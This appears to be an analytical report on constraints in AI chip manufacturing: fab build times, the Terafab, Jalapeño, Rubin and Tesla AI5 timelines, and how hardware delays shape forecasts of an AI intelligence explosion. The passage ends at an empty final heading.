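In October 2026 Musk said he expected his companies to have 2.5 to 3 gigawatts of AI computing by the end of the year and would be surprised if they didn't reach 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*, 2026). The plan includes a cluster of 440,000 Nvidia processors. At an assumed 2.5 kilowatts per processor, including cooling and networking, that cluster would use 1.1 gigawatts, so the roughly 10 gigawatts he expects to add in 2027 would take about nine such clusters.

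### Which shortage matters most now

Chips were the main limit for the largest cloud companies in 2026. In January, Wei told analysts that one of these companies had planned its power supply five or six years earlier and now considered TSMC's chips the bottleneck. He had also looked into the supply of turbines, racks and cooling, and described it as "so far, so good". By October, TSMC had sent teams to the United States to check on data centres and their power, and Wei called the feedback very positive.

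This evidence is somewhat one-sided. A cloud company that wants more wafers has good reason to tell TSMC that its buildings will be ready. Ganglani reports that investors were worried about continued bottlenecks in data-centre construction. A company that didn't plan its power supply years ago is in a much worse position than Wei's customer.

Among the parts of the chip itself, leading-edge wafers are probably in the shortest supply. Packaging capacity can grow faster, and memory makers can still divert wafers from PCs and phones to HBM. TSMC has less room to divert wafers from other products, because many of its other leading-edge customers also want more. But HBM could become the main limit if wafer supply catches up first. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that TSMC has nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants in development and expects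 its 2nm capacity to more than double in 2027.

### Prefabrication and robots

Builders can save time by making parts of a fab elsewhere, such as pipe racks or sections of cleanroom ceiling, while other crews prepare the site. This also moves work to places where skilled labour is easier to find. If prefabrication cut a third off the 24 months that construction takes in America, the building would be ready after 30 months instead of 38. Installing machines and ramping up production would take another 18 months, so the total would fall from 56 months to 48, or by 14%.

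Exyte suggests "virtual commissioning", in which engineers test a digital model of the plant before construction. This could prevent rework by catching mistakes such as a pipe and a cable tray planned for the same place. Exyte would probably gain business from more elaborate planning, and Tom's Hardware gives no figure for the time saved.

Robots could help with the shortage of skilled workers. Contractors can already buy robots that drill holes in ceilings or mark out floors, but these do a small part of the work. Fitting 100,000 connections in cramped spaces is much harder for a robot.

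### Terafab

Musk's Terafab is the most ambitious attempt to build chip factories faster. Tesla and SpaceX want to make, package and test processors and memory at one site in Texas. When Musk announced the project in March 2026, the target was 100,000 wafers a month and eventually a million, at an initial cost of $20 to $25 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *10 Game-Changing Facts About Elon Musk's Terafab AI Chip Megafactory in 2026* (2026). By May the planned investment was $55 billion, with an option to increase it to $119 billion.

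Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) reports that work on the $16.8 billion first phase of Terafab started in October. Photographs from late November show new buildings going up, according to *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026). The companies plan to make a test chip with SRAM at a smaller research site in Austin in May or June 2027, and to start volume production in Texas in the second half of 2028.

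That leaves 21 to 26 months from the start of construction to volume production. The American average in the 2010s was 30 months, and TSMC needed about 42 months for its first Arizona fab. If Terafab kept to Wei's figures, it would finish ramping up between late 2029 and late 2031. Musk called the dates "highly aspirational" and said they had "big error bars".

The project avoids some common delays. It will generate its own power from natural gas and take water from a nearby reservoir. Intel is contributing its 14A process, so Terafab doesn't have to develop a node from scratch. Musk says ASML and other suppliers have brought deliveries forward. But unofficial sources cited by Tom's Hardware expect the first EUV machine in mid-2027, about when the test chip is due. If that date is right and the test chip needs EUV, there is almost no time to install the machine and get it working.

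Terafab also lacks an experienced operator. TSMC is discussing whether it could use part of the site. Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any such fab, but Musk says his companies will run Terafab themselves. Observer notes that these positions don't rule out cooperation, though neither side has announced a deal.

The long-term target is much harder to believe than the first phase. By the same calculation as before, a million wafers a month would take about 170 EUV machines, or nearly four years of ASML's EUV sales at the 2024 rate. Memory wafers need fewer EUV exposures and the most advanced processors need more, so the actual number could be quite different. But ASML would still have to expand greatly or leave its other customers short.

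### What more money can buy

Money speeds up the last steps. It pays for turbines, empty buildings and crews that work through the night, and xAI used it to turn an empty factory into a data centre in four months. Extra money takes much longer to have an effect on fabs. In January, TSMC's 2026 investment budget was $52–56 billion. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) gives a figure of $60–64 billion for October. Over the same months, TSMC moved its target for the second Arizona fab from the second half of 2027 to the third quarter of that year.

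SK Hynix isn't short of money either. Its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 83 trillion won, about twice the minimum of 40 trillion won it plans to spend on capacity in the whole year. It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders. The company may be partly choosing to limit its spending, because a memory maker that builds too much can lose heavily when prices fall. SK Hynix's shares lost half their value between the middle of the year and late October.

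Wei also worries about overbuilding. He said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, because a mistake would be a disaster for TSMC. A customer could take on some of that risk by promising to pay for the capacity whether it needs it or not. This would get more fabs started, but their first chips would still be years away.

Companies could save more time by spending money before they need the capacity. Exyte estimates that the building accounts for $4–6 billion of the more than $20 billion a fab costs. A foundry could put up the building, leave it empty and buy the machines when demand appears. Judging by the second Arizona fab, production could then start about a year and a half after the decision to equip the building, if the machines were available. Assuming a 10% annual cost of capital, keeping a $5 billion building empty would cost $500 million a year.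 A fab making 5,000 wafers a week at $20,000 each would have sales of $5.2 billion a year, so one extra year of production could pay for keeping the building empty for several years.

Intel tried a version of this from 2021, and its Ohio plant shows the risk. TrendForce reported that the plant had been delayed from 2025 to the end of 2026, and Intel later postponed it to 2030 or 2031 to match its spending to demand. An empty building saves time only if customers arrive while the owner is still willing and able to fund it.

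## Recent AI chip projects timed from design to delivery

Four recent projects have enough public dates to compare with the durations in the earlier sections: OpenAI's Jalapeño, Tesla's AI5 and AI6, and Nvidia's Rubin. The table shows where they stood in early December 2026. "Achieved" marks a step that the company says has happened or that outsiders have seen. "Announced" marks a company's plan, and "reported" marks a date that comes only from journalists, analysts or unofficial sources.

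| | Jalapeño | AI5 | AI6 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of design | mid-2024 (reported); first RTL about February 2025 (calculated below) | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| Tape-out | November 2025 (reported) | TSMC version by 15 April 2026 (achieved); Samsung version by July 2026 (reported) | no date | dies by August 2025 (achieved); whole package October 2025 (reported) |
| First samples | May 2026 (achieved) | package shown in April 2026 (achieved) | no date | with a customer by July 2026 (reported) |
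| Respins | B0 in the fab in August 2026 (reported) | none disclosed | none disclosed | none disclosed |
| First deployment | end of 2026 (announced) | robots and computing clusters first, no date (announced) | no date | August 2026 (achieved) |
| Volume | during 2027, mostly late in the year (reported) | mid-2027 (announced) | fourth quarter of 2027 at the earliest (reported) | quarter to October 2026 (achieved) |

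### When Jalapeño started

OpenAI developed Jalapeño, a chip for running trained AI models, with Broadcom, which helps other companies turn their designs into chips. The two companies claim nine months from initial design to tape-out, but OpenAI's statements point to different starting dates. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had started using its o3-mini model on the design in early 2025. Richard Ho, its head of hardware, told Tom's Hardware that "we started that work" in November 2025.

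Ho's date can't be the start of the nine months, because they would then have ended in August 2026, and OpenAI already had working samples in June. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, dates the chip's tape-out to November 2025. Nine months earlier is February 2025, which fits the o3-mini date. Ho may have confused the start with the tape-out, or he may have meant the work on a second version of the chip, which could have begun as soon as the first was finished.

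Work on OpenAI's Jalapeno chip began before the RTL work. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a timeline OpenAI showed in August, which puts the architecture concept in late 2024. Shan and colleagues date the first design work to mid-2024 and count about 16 months from hiring the team to tape-out. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI and Broadcom had been working together for over 18 months by October 2025, which puts the start of their collaboration around April 2024.

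Jalapeño's development was still fast on the longer count. It reached tape-out nine months after first RTL, compared with the 18 to 24 months that Ho calls the old baseline, and 16 months after the first hires, compared with HotHardware's two to three years from concept. By either measure, it took roughly 40% to 70% of the usual time.

### From tape-out to data centres

Manufacturing the samples took about as long as usual. Ho says the chips were first coming online in May 2026, which matches the three months of bring-up that Shan and colleagues counted by late August. May was six months after tape-out, roughly the time needed for masks, wafers and packaging at the durations given earlier. OpenAI's conference timeline shows its Codex model running in early 2026, so a few chips may have arrived sooner.

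AI seems to have helped again once the chips arrived. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the team used AI to get three open-weight (freely downloadable) models running well within two months, although the models weren't part of the original production plan. Shan and colleagues checked some of the results in OpenAI's lab. Having software ready early prevents it from delaying deployment, but doesn't make the production chips arrive sooner.

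OpenAI also decided to make a second version, the B0 stepping, which improves performance per watt by up to 25% over the original A0. Tom's Hardware considers this closer to a new generation than to a normal stepping. It suggests that the newly formed hardware team may have overlooked things in A0. OpenAI may instead have taped out early on purpose, to give its programmers real chips while the designers kept working. B0 was in the fab by 25 August, about three months after A0 came online, so the engineers had probably started on some of the changes before they had tested much.

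The design took up to 18 months if the count runs to the tape-out of B0, the respin. This doesn't cancel the time saved, because the old baseline also stops at the first tape-out and most chips need a respin. But the saving would be smaller if a few more months of design could have made B0 unnecessary.

OpenAI will probably make B0 in volume, because the computing speed in its published specification matches the one Shan and colleagues give for B0. Even without priority in the fab, the first B0 chips should be ready by about February 2027. Deployments in 2026 may therefore have to use A0.

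In June, OpenAI promised "initial deployment by the end of 2026" and expansion in later years, which is less than the gigawatt by year-end that some coverage implied. In August it was still working on production qualification. By late October it still intended to start using its own chips in 2026 but also planned to buy Google's, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google's chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026). Shan and colleagues expect Jalapeño production to rise gradually through 2027, with most output at the end of the year.

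On 1 December OpenAI was in talks to put about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips into a data centre it would lease from SB Energy (CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips*, citing The Information). SB Energy was still negotiating the loans to build it out. If each 700-watt chip needs another 700 watts for cooling, networking and other overhead, the site would hold about 210,000 chips. At 70 dies a wafer and a 49% yield, making them would take about 6,000 wafers, little more than a week's output from the 5,000-wafer fab in the earlier examples. The timing of a site this size therefore depends more on B0, qualification, memory, a place in TSMC's queue and a finished building than on how fast a fab works.

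If most of the chips arrive in late 2027, the time from first RTL to delivery will be about 33 months. With an ordinary design phase and the same later steps, it would have been 42 to 48 months. Cutting design time by half or more would therefore have shortened the total by 21–31%.

### How much of the saving came from AI

OpenAI attributes the speed to its hardware and software engineers working closely together, Broadcom's experience, and AI models that accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process". It doesn't say how many months each saved.

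Ho told a Synopsys event that his engineers ran hundreds of AI agents overnight to work on verification, timing and circuit area, according to Futurum Group. The agents read the logs, looked for faults and adjusted the tools' settings. ServeTheHome reports that the team made major changes until the day it froze the RTL. That supports OpenAI's account, since a team can risk late changes only if it can recheck them quickly.

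The only published figure for the time OpenAI's models saved is about a month. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of saving weeks, and the models found about twenty improvements that would have taken people another month, according to *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, Briefly's summary of a Business Insider article. One month is 7–11% of the 9 to 15 months that OpenAI saved against Ho's baseline. Brockman was talking about optimising the circuits, so faster verification may have saved more, but OpenAI has published no figure for that.

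There are several other explanations for the speed:

- The team chose a simpler design. Ho says it avoided 3D stacking, which puts dies on top of each other, and co-packaged optics, which builds optical links into the package.
- It didn't have to wait for a new process node. Jalapeño uses a version of TSMC's 3nm node, which has been in volume production since 2022.
- Broadcom reuses a lot of its logic from one custom chip to the next, as Tom's Hardware points out. Ho insists that OpenAI started without "a line of code", but that could be true of OpenAI's part while Broadcom brought proven circuits for the rest.
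- The people were experienced. Ho and others had worked on Google's TPUs.

Futurum Group also credits Broadcom's packaging technology, but its main example is a platform for 3D stacking, which Jalapeño doesn't use. OpenAI relied on standard EDA tools for the final checks before tape-out because Ho sees "no real alternative today". AI could prepare the design for those checks but not replace them.

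Shan and colleagues take the schedule as proof that AI accelerates chip design. They also say that OpenAI spent a lot of money, made pragmatic decisions and had an excellent team. Those factors could also explain the schedule, so it is rather weak evidence that AI made the difference. A proper test would need a similar team to design a similar chip without AI, and nobody has an incentive to pay for that.

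Ho says the AI models "improved enormously" during the project, so the team must have used much weaker ones in the early months. If AI was the main reason for the speed, OpenAI should need well under nine months for a second chip of similar difficulty. Ho wouldn't promise even nine months, only that future chips would take less time than they would without AI. The public evidence supports a saving of weeks from AI. A saving of several months is plausible, but OpenAI would have to publish far more about the project to show it.

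### Nvidia's Rubin

Nvidia's newest platform, Rubin, shows how much the schedule depends on the steps after tape-out. Its dies were already in the fab in August 2025, and Shan and colleagues date the complete package's tape-out to October, a month before Jalapeño's.

Nvidia began ramping up production of Vera Rubin components in spring 2026 and shipped the first racks to paying customers in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to 25 October (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026)). Nvidia says its largest cloud customers had the systems in service within about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

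Rubin took about a year to go from dies in the fab to racks on sale. Tom's Hardware gives nine to 12 months as typical for a complex chip to enter production if it needs no respin, and expects a platform with several new chips to take longer. A year was therefore quick for Rubin, which had six new chips.

Nvidia can't have waited long before committing to production. TSMC takes four to six months to make the wafers and package the chips, so it must have started the wafers for the August racks by about March, five months after the package taped out. Nvidia also reserves supplies in advance. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in the six months to October 2026, and multiyear memory contracts accounted for most of the latest increase.

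The two chips taped out a month apart, but most of the Jalapeño chips are due about a year after Rubin's $20 billion quarter. That gap is about equal to the total time OpenAI saved in design.

Rubin also kept Nvidia to its yearly releases, which overlapping projects are enough to explain.

### Tesla's AI5 and AI6

Tesla designs its own AI chips for cars, robots and data centres, and its AI5 chip has repeatedly missed its dates (Electrek, 2026). In June 2024 Elon Musk said that AI5 would be in vehicles in the second half of 2025. He called the design "finished" in July 2025, but "almost done" six months later. By then Tesla had moved volume production to mid-2027, so its Cybercab robotaxi had to launch with the older AI4. Musk announced the tape-out on 15 April 2026. If Tesla meets its current date, AI5 will reach volume production three years after Musk's first promise, instead of the 13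 to 18 months he originally implied.

The tape-out date of Tesla's AI5 chip is doubtful. *Tesla AI5 AI Chip Taped Out, Elon Musk Shares First Pictures* (Mujtaba, 2026) dates the tape-out to the last week of March, based on a code on the chip in Musk's photograph. But such codes normally show when a package was made, which happens after the fab has produced the chip. If first silicon takes 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out, the chip was taped out in January or earlier, unless the package in the photograph was a mock-up. *Tesla Tapes Out AI5 Self-Driving Chip* (Doolpa, 2026), a less reliable source, reports that Tesla expected its first samples later in 2026, which would fit a mock-up better.

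Tesla is having AI5 made by both TSMC and Samsung, which requires two layouts. The version for Samsung's 2nm node taped out by July 2026, several months after TSMC's (Tom's Hardware, *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*, 2026). *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) reports that the news came from a Samsung engineer's LinkedIn post, which he deleted after the press picked it up. A second foundry gives Tesla more capacity and a partial backup, but it doesn't get the first chips made sooner.

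The chip's purpose has also changed. TechRadar's *Elon Musk reveals Tesla’s powerful new AI5 chip* (2026) reports that Musk said in April that AI5 would go first into Tesla's Optimus robots and computing clusters. Tesla would need several hundred thousand finished boards to switch over its car production lines. In December The Information reported that Tesla had scrapped an intermediate chip, AI4.5, because of problems with memory bandwidth, and was considering adapting AI5 and AI6 for cars (Arora, *Tesla scraps AI4.5 chip over memory issues*). Reuters couldn't verify the report. If it is right, the chip that Musk promised for cars in 2025 may need further changes before Tesla can use it in them.

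Samsung is due to make AI6 at its new plant in Taylor, Texas, under a $16.5 billion contract from July 2025. Doolpa puts mass production no earlier than the fourth quarter of 2027 and blames Samsung's 2nm yields. If that explanation is correct, the Samsung version of AI5 is at risk of delay too, since it uses the same plant and a 2nm process. Faster design wouldn't help either chip, because Samsung has to solve the yield problem in the fab.

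Musk has also suggested a nine-month design cycle for the chips after AI5. If AI5 reaches volume production in mid-2027 and AI6 at the end of that year, the gap between them will be shorter than nine months, but only because AI5 was so late.

### What companies leave out

Companies choose the start and end points of the timelines they report, and they say little about projects that fail. If ten companies try to design a chip in nine months and one succeeds, the public mostly hears about that one. Tesla didn't announce the end of AI4.5, and Shan and colleagues mention chip programmes at Meta and Microsoft that have been running for much longer than OpenAI's without succeeding.

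Respins are just as hard to count. The B0 respin is public because it makes Jalapeño look better. A respin that only fixed mistakes would be less likely to appear in a conference talk, so Rubin and AI5, listed as "none disclosed", may still have had respins.

Jalapeño shows that a large AI chip on an existing node can go from first RTL to tape-out in nine months, at least with an experienced partner and plenty of money. Forecasters can't predict from this one case how long the next company will need.

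### Whether fast projects will follow one another

Ho doubts that OpenAI will run such projects back to back, because a slightly better chip isn't worth the switch. Recent TSMC nodes have come two and a half to three years apart, so a company that taped out a chip every nine months would design three or four for each node. Only the first would benefit from the move to smaller transistors, and the others would have to improve through better circuits, memory or packaging. B0 shows that such improvements can be worthwhile, but a first chip probably leaves more room for them than a third.

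OpenAI is aiming for better performance per watt with its second chip and for fast responses at a lower cost with its third. The second was close to tape-out in September 2026. If it tapes out around the end of the year, it will do so about 13 months after the first, but OpenAI hasn't said when the second design began, so its design time is unknown. Futurum Group suggests watching whether the second chip ships faster than the first. The most informative measure would be the time from the first RTL to the tape-out of the version that goes into volume production, because it would include any delay from a respin of a rushed first version.

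## What these delays imply for forecasts of AI progress

OpenAI's models helped to design Jalapeño, a chip built to run OpenAI's models. If AI gets much better at such work, it could design better chips, which would provide more computing power to train and run still better AI. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. How fast hardware could contribute to one depends heavily on how long each cycle of chip design, manufacturing and AI development takes.

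### Three loops with different delays

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, divides the process into three loops:

- Software. AI improves training methods, data and the ways people use a trained model.
- Chip technology. AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of factories turns out better chips.
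- Chip production. AI and robots build and run more chip factories, and even mine the raw materials.

| Loop | Delay | Cause of the delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months | training a new model | 50% | a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | many months | fitting new technology into factories and making a stock of new chips | 65% | a millionfold |
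| Chip production | years | building new fabs | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

The last column gives estimates of how far each loop could raise effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) before reaching physical limits.

A loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, because each doubling then takes less time than the one before. In the past, doubling all the inputs to hardware research led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. AI that adds only thinking, without more laboratories and test wafers, should achieve less. The percentages are rough guesses that leave out regulation and conflict. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain the reasoning behind them in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, which they call "a rough research note".

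The feedback loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest, so a hardware loop could be strong enough to accelerate and still add little to AI progress for years.

"Many months" is about right for a new chip design on an existing process node. Forethought says factories can often start on a new design without delay, but in the 30-month example used earlier, the steps after tape-out would still take 12 months. Improvements to the manufacturing process take longer, nearly three years for Intel's 18A node, and a better lithography machine has to be built and installed before factories can use it.

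### How a delay slows growth

Suppose that the computing power added each year is proportional to the amount that existed some time ago:

computing power added per year = g × computing power a time L ago

Here L is the delay and g is the strength of the loop. If growth settles at a steady rate r, the amount a time L ago was smaller by a factor of e^(rL), where e is about 2.718. That gives:

r × e^(rL) = g

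Computing power doubles every 0.69 ÷ r years. With g at 2 a year and no delay, r is 2 and the doubling time is about 4 months. A one-year delay lowers r to 0.85 and lengthens the doubling time to about 10 months. The rate falls because growth then depends on the computing power of a year earlier, which at that rate was 43% of today's, and 43% of 2 is about 0.85.

| Delay | Doubling time, g = 2 | Doubling time, g = 4 |
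|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 1 year | 10 months | 7 months |
| 3 years | 17 months | 13 months |

Making the loop twice as strong halves the doubling time if there is no delay, but cuts it by only about a quarter if the delay is three years. Halving that three-year delay instead cuts the doubling time more, to 12 months. With g at 2, halving the delay helps more than making the loop twice as strong whenever the delay is longer than about 17 months.

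This example is only an illustration, and the value of 2 is invented. The formula leaves out limits on energy and materials and the growing difficulty of finding improvements, which would all reduce g over time. Smarter AI could raise g. The formula also uses one delay for everything, although a new design reaches customers much sooner than chips from a new fab do. It omits software that gets more out of existing chips, the retirement of old chips, and expansion that people would pay for without any help from AI. Growth also takes a while to settle at the steady rate.

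Some models without delays produce a "singularity", meaning that a quantity such as computing power reaches infinity at a finite date. People use such models to describe very fast growth, though few expect a literal singularity. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that a singularity is impossible if each cycle of the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, however much each cycle adds. Growth can still be faster than exponential.

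The paper illustrates a shrinking delay with a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If each round also needs six months of manufacturing that faster thinking can't shorten, ten doublings take nine years instead of just under four, and each later doubling takes about six months. A fixed delay can therefore rule out a singularity even though speed still doubles four times as often as at the original two-year pace.

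### How published forecasts treat hardware

Tom Davidson's takeoff model estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. According to *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, his median estimate is 2.9 years, with an 80% chance that it takes between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The post's own view is more conservative.

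If a new chip design takes a year to reach data centres, a transition of median length would leave time for nearly three rounds of better chips. According to figures from C.C. Wei of TSMC, a new fab needs three to five years to reach full output, so no fab started during that transition would reach full output before it ended. The fastest transition, at under ten months, would run entirely on chips that were already designed when it began. The slowest would leave time for a dozen rounds of chips and three generations of fabs.

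Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats hardware delays mainly as costs. In the model, spending on hardware research immediately starts to raise the computing power a dollar buys, but only for new chips, whereas better software also improves existing ones. Expanding quickly also costs more per unit because suppliers have trouble keeping up.

The difference between old and new chips matters less when total computing power grows fast. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* estimates that AI computing power has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of the computing power in use at the end of a year was added during that year. Treating delay as a cost works well for spare capacity and priority batches, which customers can buy, but less well for wafer processing, which takes weeks at any price.

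The AI 2027 scenario, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, comes with a separate forecast of computing power. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that the world's total will grow by a factor of 2.25 each year, from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 processors in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The projection combines annual growth by a factor of 1.65 in chip output and 1.35 in the efficiency of each chip.

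Even in this scenario, AI-run hardware research has very little effect by 2027. It makes the average new chip 2.4 times as efficient as an H100, instead of 2.2 times. According to Dean, this is because improvements keep getting harder and AI companies direct most of their automated research elsewhere. With Dean's production figures, the better chips add the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or 5%, to the total, which is as much as the industry would add in three weeks anyway.

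Dean expected wafers to be plentiful until after 2027, when a shortage would slow the growth of chip output to 1.25 times a year. With efficiency still growing 1.35 times a year, computing power would then double every 16 months instead of every 10. The shortage seems to have come early, since chips were already scarce in January 2026. But Epoch AI's measured growth rate is well above Dean's forecast, although the two may not count the same chips. Errors in forecasting ordinary supply can therefore matter far more than the 5% that Dean attributes to AI.

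Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in computing power or staff. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Their condition is:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because research effort and the efficiency of AI software have both roughly tripled each year. The index rises by 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e. With these values, acceleration requires each index point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%, based on Anthropic staff who reported working four times as fast after a 16-point improvement, and they think even that is probably too high.

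On these numbers, the software loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Chips could make up the rest if better AI earns more money and companies spend it on computing power. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for this larger loop but leave it out of their calibration, partly because the loop is slower. They list hardware research as future work. With the same numbers, their formula implies that acceleration would become self-sustaining if each index point also raised the money for training chips by about 6%. The threshold would be lower if the money also paid for chips to run experiments. There is little direct evidence about the true figure.

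The formula contains no delay, so it can show whether progress would eventually accelerate but not how soon. In a note published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

A simple simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster result. Fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. By Wei's figures, that is enough time for one generation of new fabs, or two at best. If the growth needs much more hardware than those fabs can supply, the rest would have to come from fabs that companies are already building or from better use of existing ones.

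### Why hardware feedback may stay slow

An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than an engineer still has to wait for wafers to be processed. In the earlier example of developing a process node, choosing each experiment instantly saved only a tenth of the time. Such waits get longer further back in the supply chain. According to Forethought's 2026 paper, a new prompt takes seconds to test, while a successor to EUV lithography could take decades to develop. The paper predicts that AI will shorten many of these development cycles substantially, but that each will have a minimum length.

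Politics can add further delay. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count cited by Cunningham and colleagues. They also point out that if AI progress depends on more computing power, even small obstacles to selling AI could reduce the money available for chips.

The first of three main replies to this case is that new designs don't need new fabs. That does make chip design the fastest hardware loop, but most of the improvement in chips may come from elsewhere. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin processor to be about 2.4 times as fast as its predecessor, and attributed a factor of 1.7 to TSMC's newer process node, 1.2 to a larger die and only 1.1 to everything else. An AI limited to redesigning chips for existing nodes would have to find gains much larger than that factor of 1.1, perhaps by making chips more specialised.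 It might manage this, especially on young designs, but OpenAI's gains of up to 14% on blocks of AMD's processor are far smaller than the 70% Dean attributed to the new node.

Another reply is that companies would pay far more for speed if AI became much more valuable. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs $2 an hour to run, does the work of a human knowledge worker, and earns $20 or even $200 an hour. At $20 an hour, a wafer with 34 working chips would earn about $100,000 more for each week it arrived early, which is five times the $20,000 wafer price assumed earlier.

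At such prices, the extra spending after tape-out that Negele considered unprofitable today would pay off. Companies would willingly risk money on untested wafers to get their first production chips in week 34 instead of week 74, as in the earlier example. But those chips would still take 34 weeks, and paying for priority stops helping when every customer offers more money. The $20 figure is also speculative, and earnings per chip would probably fall as more chips came into use.

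The strongest reply is that software can advance while new hardware is being developed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the first AI able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better AI within months, on a fixed amount of computing power. If so, the hardware delay wouldn't prevent a rapid rise in capabilities, and it would matter less afterwards because the better AI could look for ways to shorten it.

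However, software research may itself need more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside final training runs. They also discuss evidence that many software improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping until companies had enough computing power to exploit them, so software progress would also depend on how fast fabs could make chips. Researchers may also have found such algorithms because their computers kept getting larger, and might find different ones if that growth stopped.

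Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that research can't always be divided among more workers. A million AI researchers can't necessarily do in a day what a thousand could do in nearly three years, because some experiments depend on the results of others.

Forethought describes three plausible outcomes:

- Gradual. Software and chip research aren't enough, so progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates over time as AI expands chip production.
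- Bumpy. Software raises effective compute about a thousandfold, then slows, and progress waits for hardware.
- Rapid. Software raises it a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the hardware delays before progress has slowed noticeably.

Manufacturing times matter most in the gradual and bumpy cases. They matter less in the rapid case only if the AI can shorten steps that have a physical minimum, and nobody has shown that it could. A software surge followed by a wait for hardware seems at least as plausible as one that continues without a pause.

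### Robots that build factories

Robots could in theory remove the shortage of factories by building fabs, power stations and more robots, which would in turn build still more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) includes this "industrial explosion" among the developments that could follow an intelligence explosion.

Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, factories and chips, so production keeps growing exponentially even without new ideas. If the robots also get better, growth accelerates. This is why Forethought gives chip production the highest chance of accelerating by itself. In a review of growth theory, the economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that self-replicating machines would dramatically raise economic growth, while automating research alone might not.

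On the maximum speed, Forethought points out that the number of fruit flies, and therefore of fruit fly brains, can double in days. Machines might eventually do as well or better. The comparison is weak evidence for chips, as Forethought partly concedes, because a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software and flexible computing hardware might take longer to make. Flies also eat food made by other organisms, while a self-reproducing chip industry would have to start from ore.

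The delay formula gives a more cautious forecast. If robots and factories could produce their own equivalent once a year (g = 1) and new factories started work immediately, industry would double every 8 months. If each new factory took three years to start, as fabs roughly do now, industry would double every two years and take 33 years to grow 100,000-fold. With a six-month delay, that growth would take 16 years. These figures assume that robots do all the work from the start, which they are far from doing.

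AI computing power now doubles about every seven months, faster than in any of these cases, because chipmakers have been shifting existing capacity to AI. Dean estimates that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's 5nm and 3nm production in 2023. Once AI has taken most of the capacity it can get, growth in AI computing power will have to slow to the rate at which the industry expands. Robots would then have to raise that rate a lot just to maintain today's pace.

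Robots would also have to reproduce the fab's supply chain, as well as the fab itself. Each fab needs EUV machines, which need mirrors that only Zeiss makes, and Zeiss needs machines of its own. If robots could assemble buildings but not make those mirrors, the number of EUV machines would limit the growth of leading-edge chip production. Robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress, and AI developers lack much of the specialised knowledge that engineers in these companies pass on to one another. Raw materials could also run short, although in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

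An industrial explosion therefore seems possible in the long run, but it is a poor reason to expect many more chips in the first few years after AI automates research. Robots that shorten individual jobs, such as connecting machines in a finished building, could help sooner.

### Measurements that would change the forecasts

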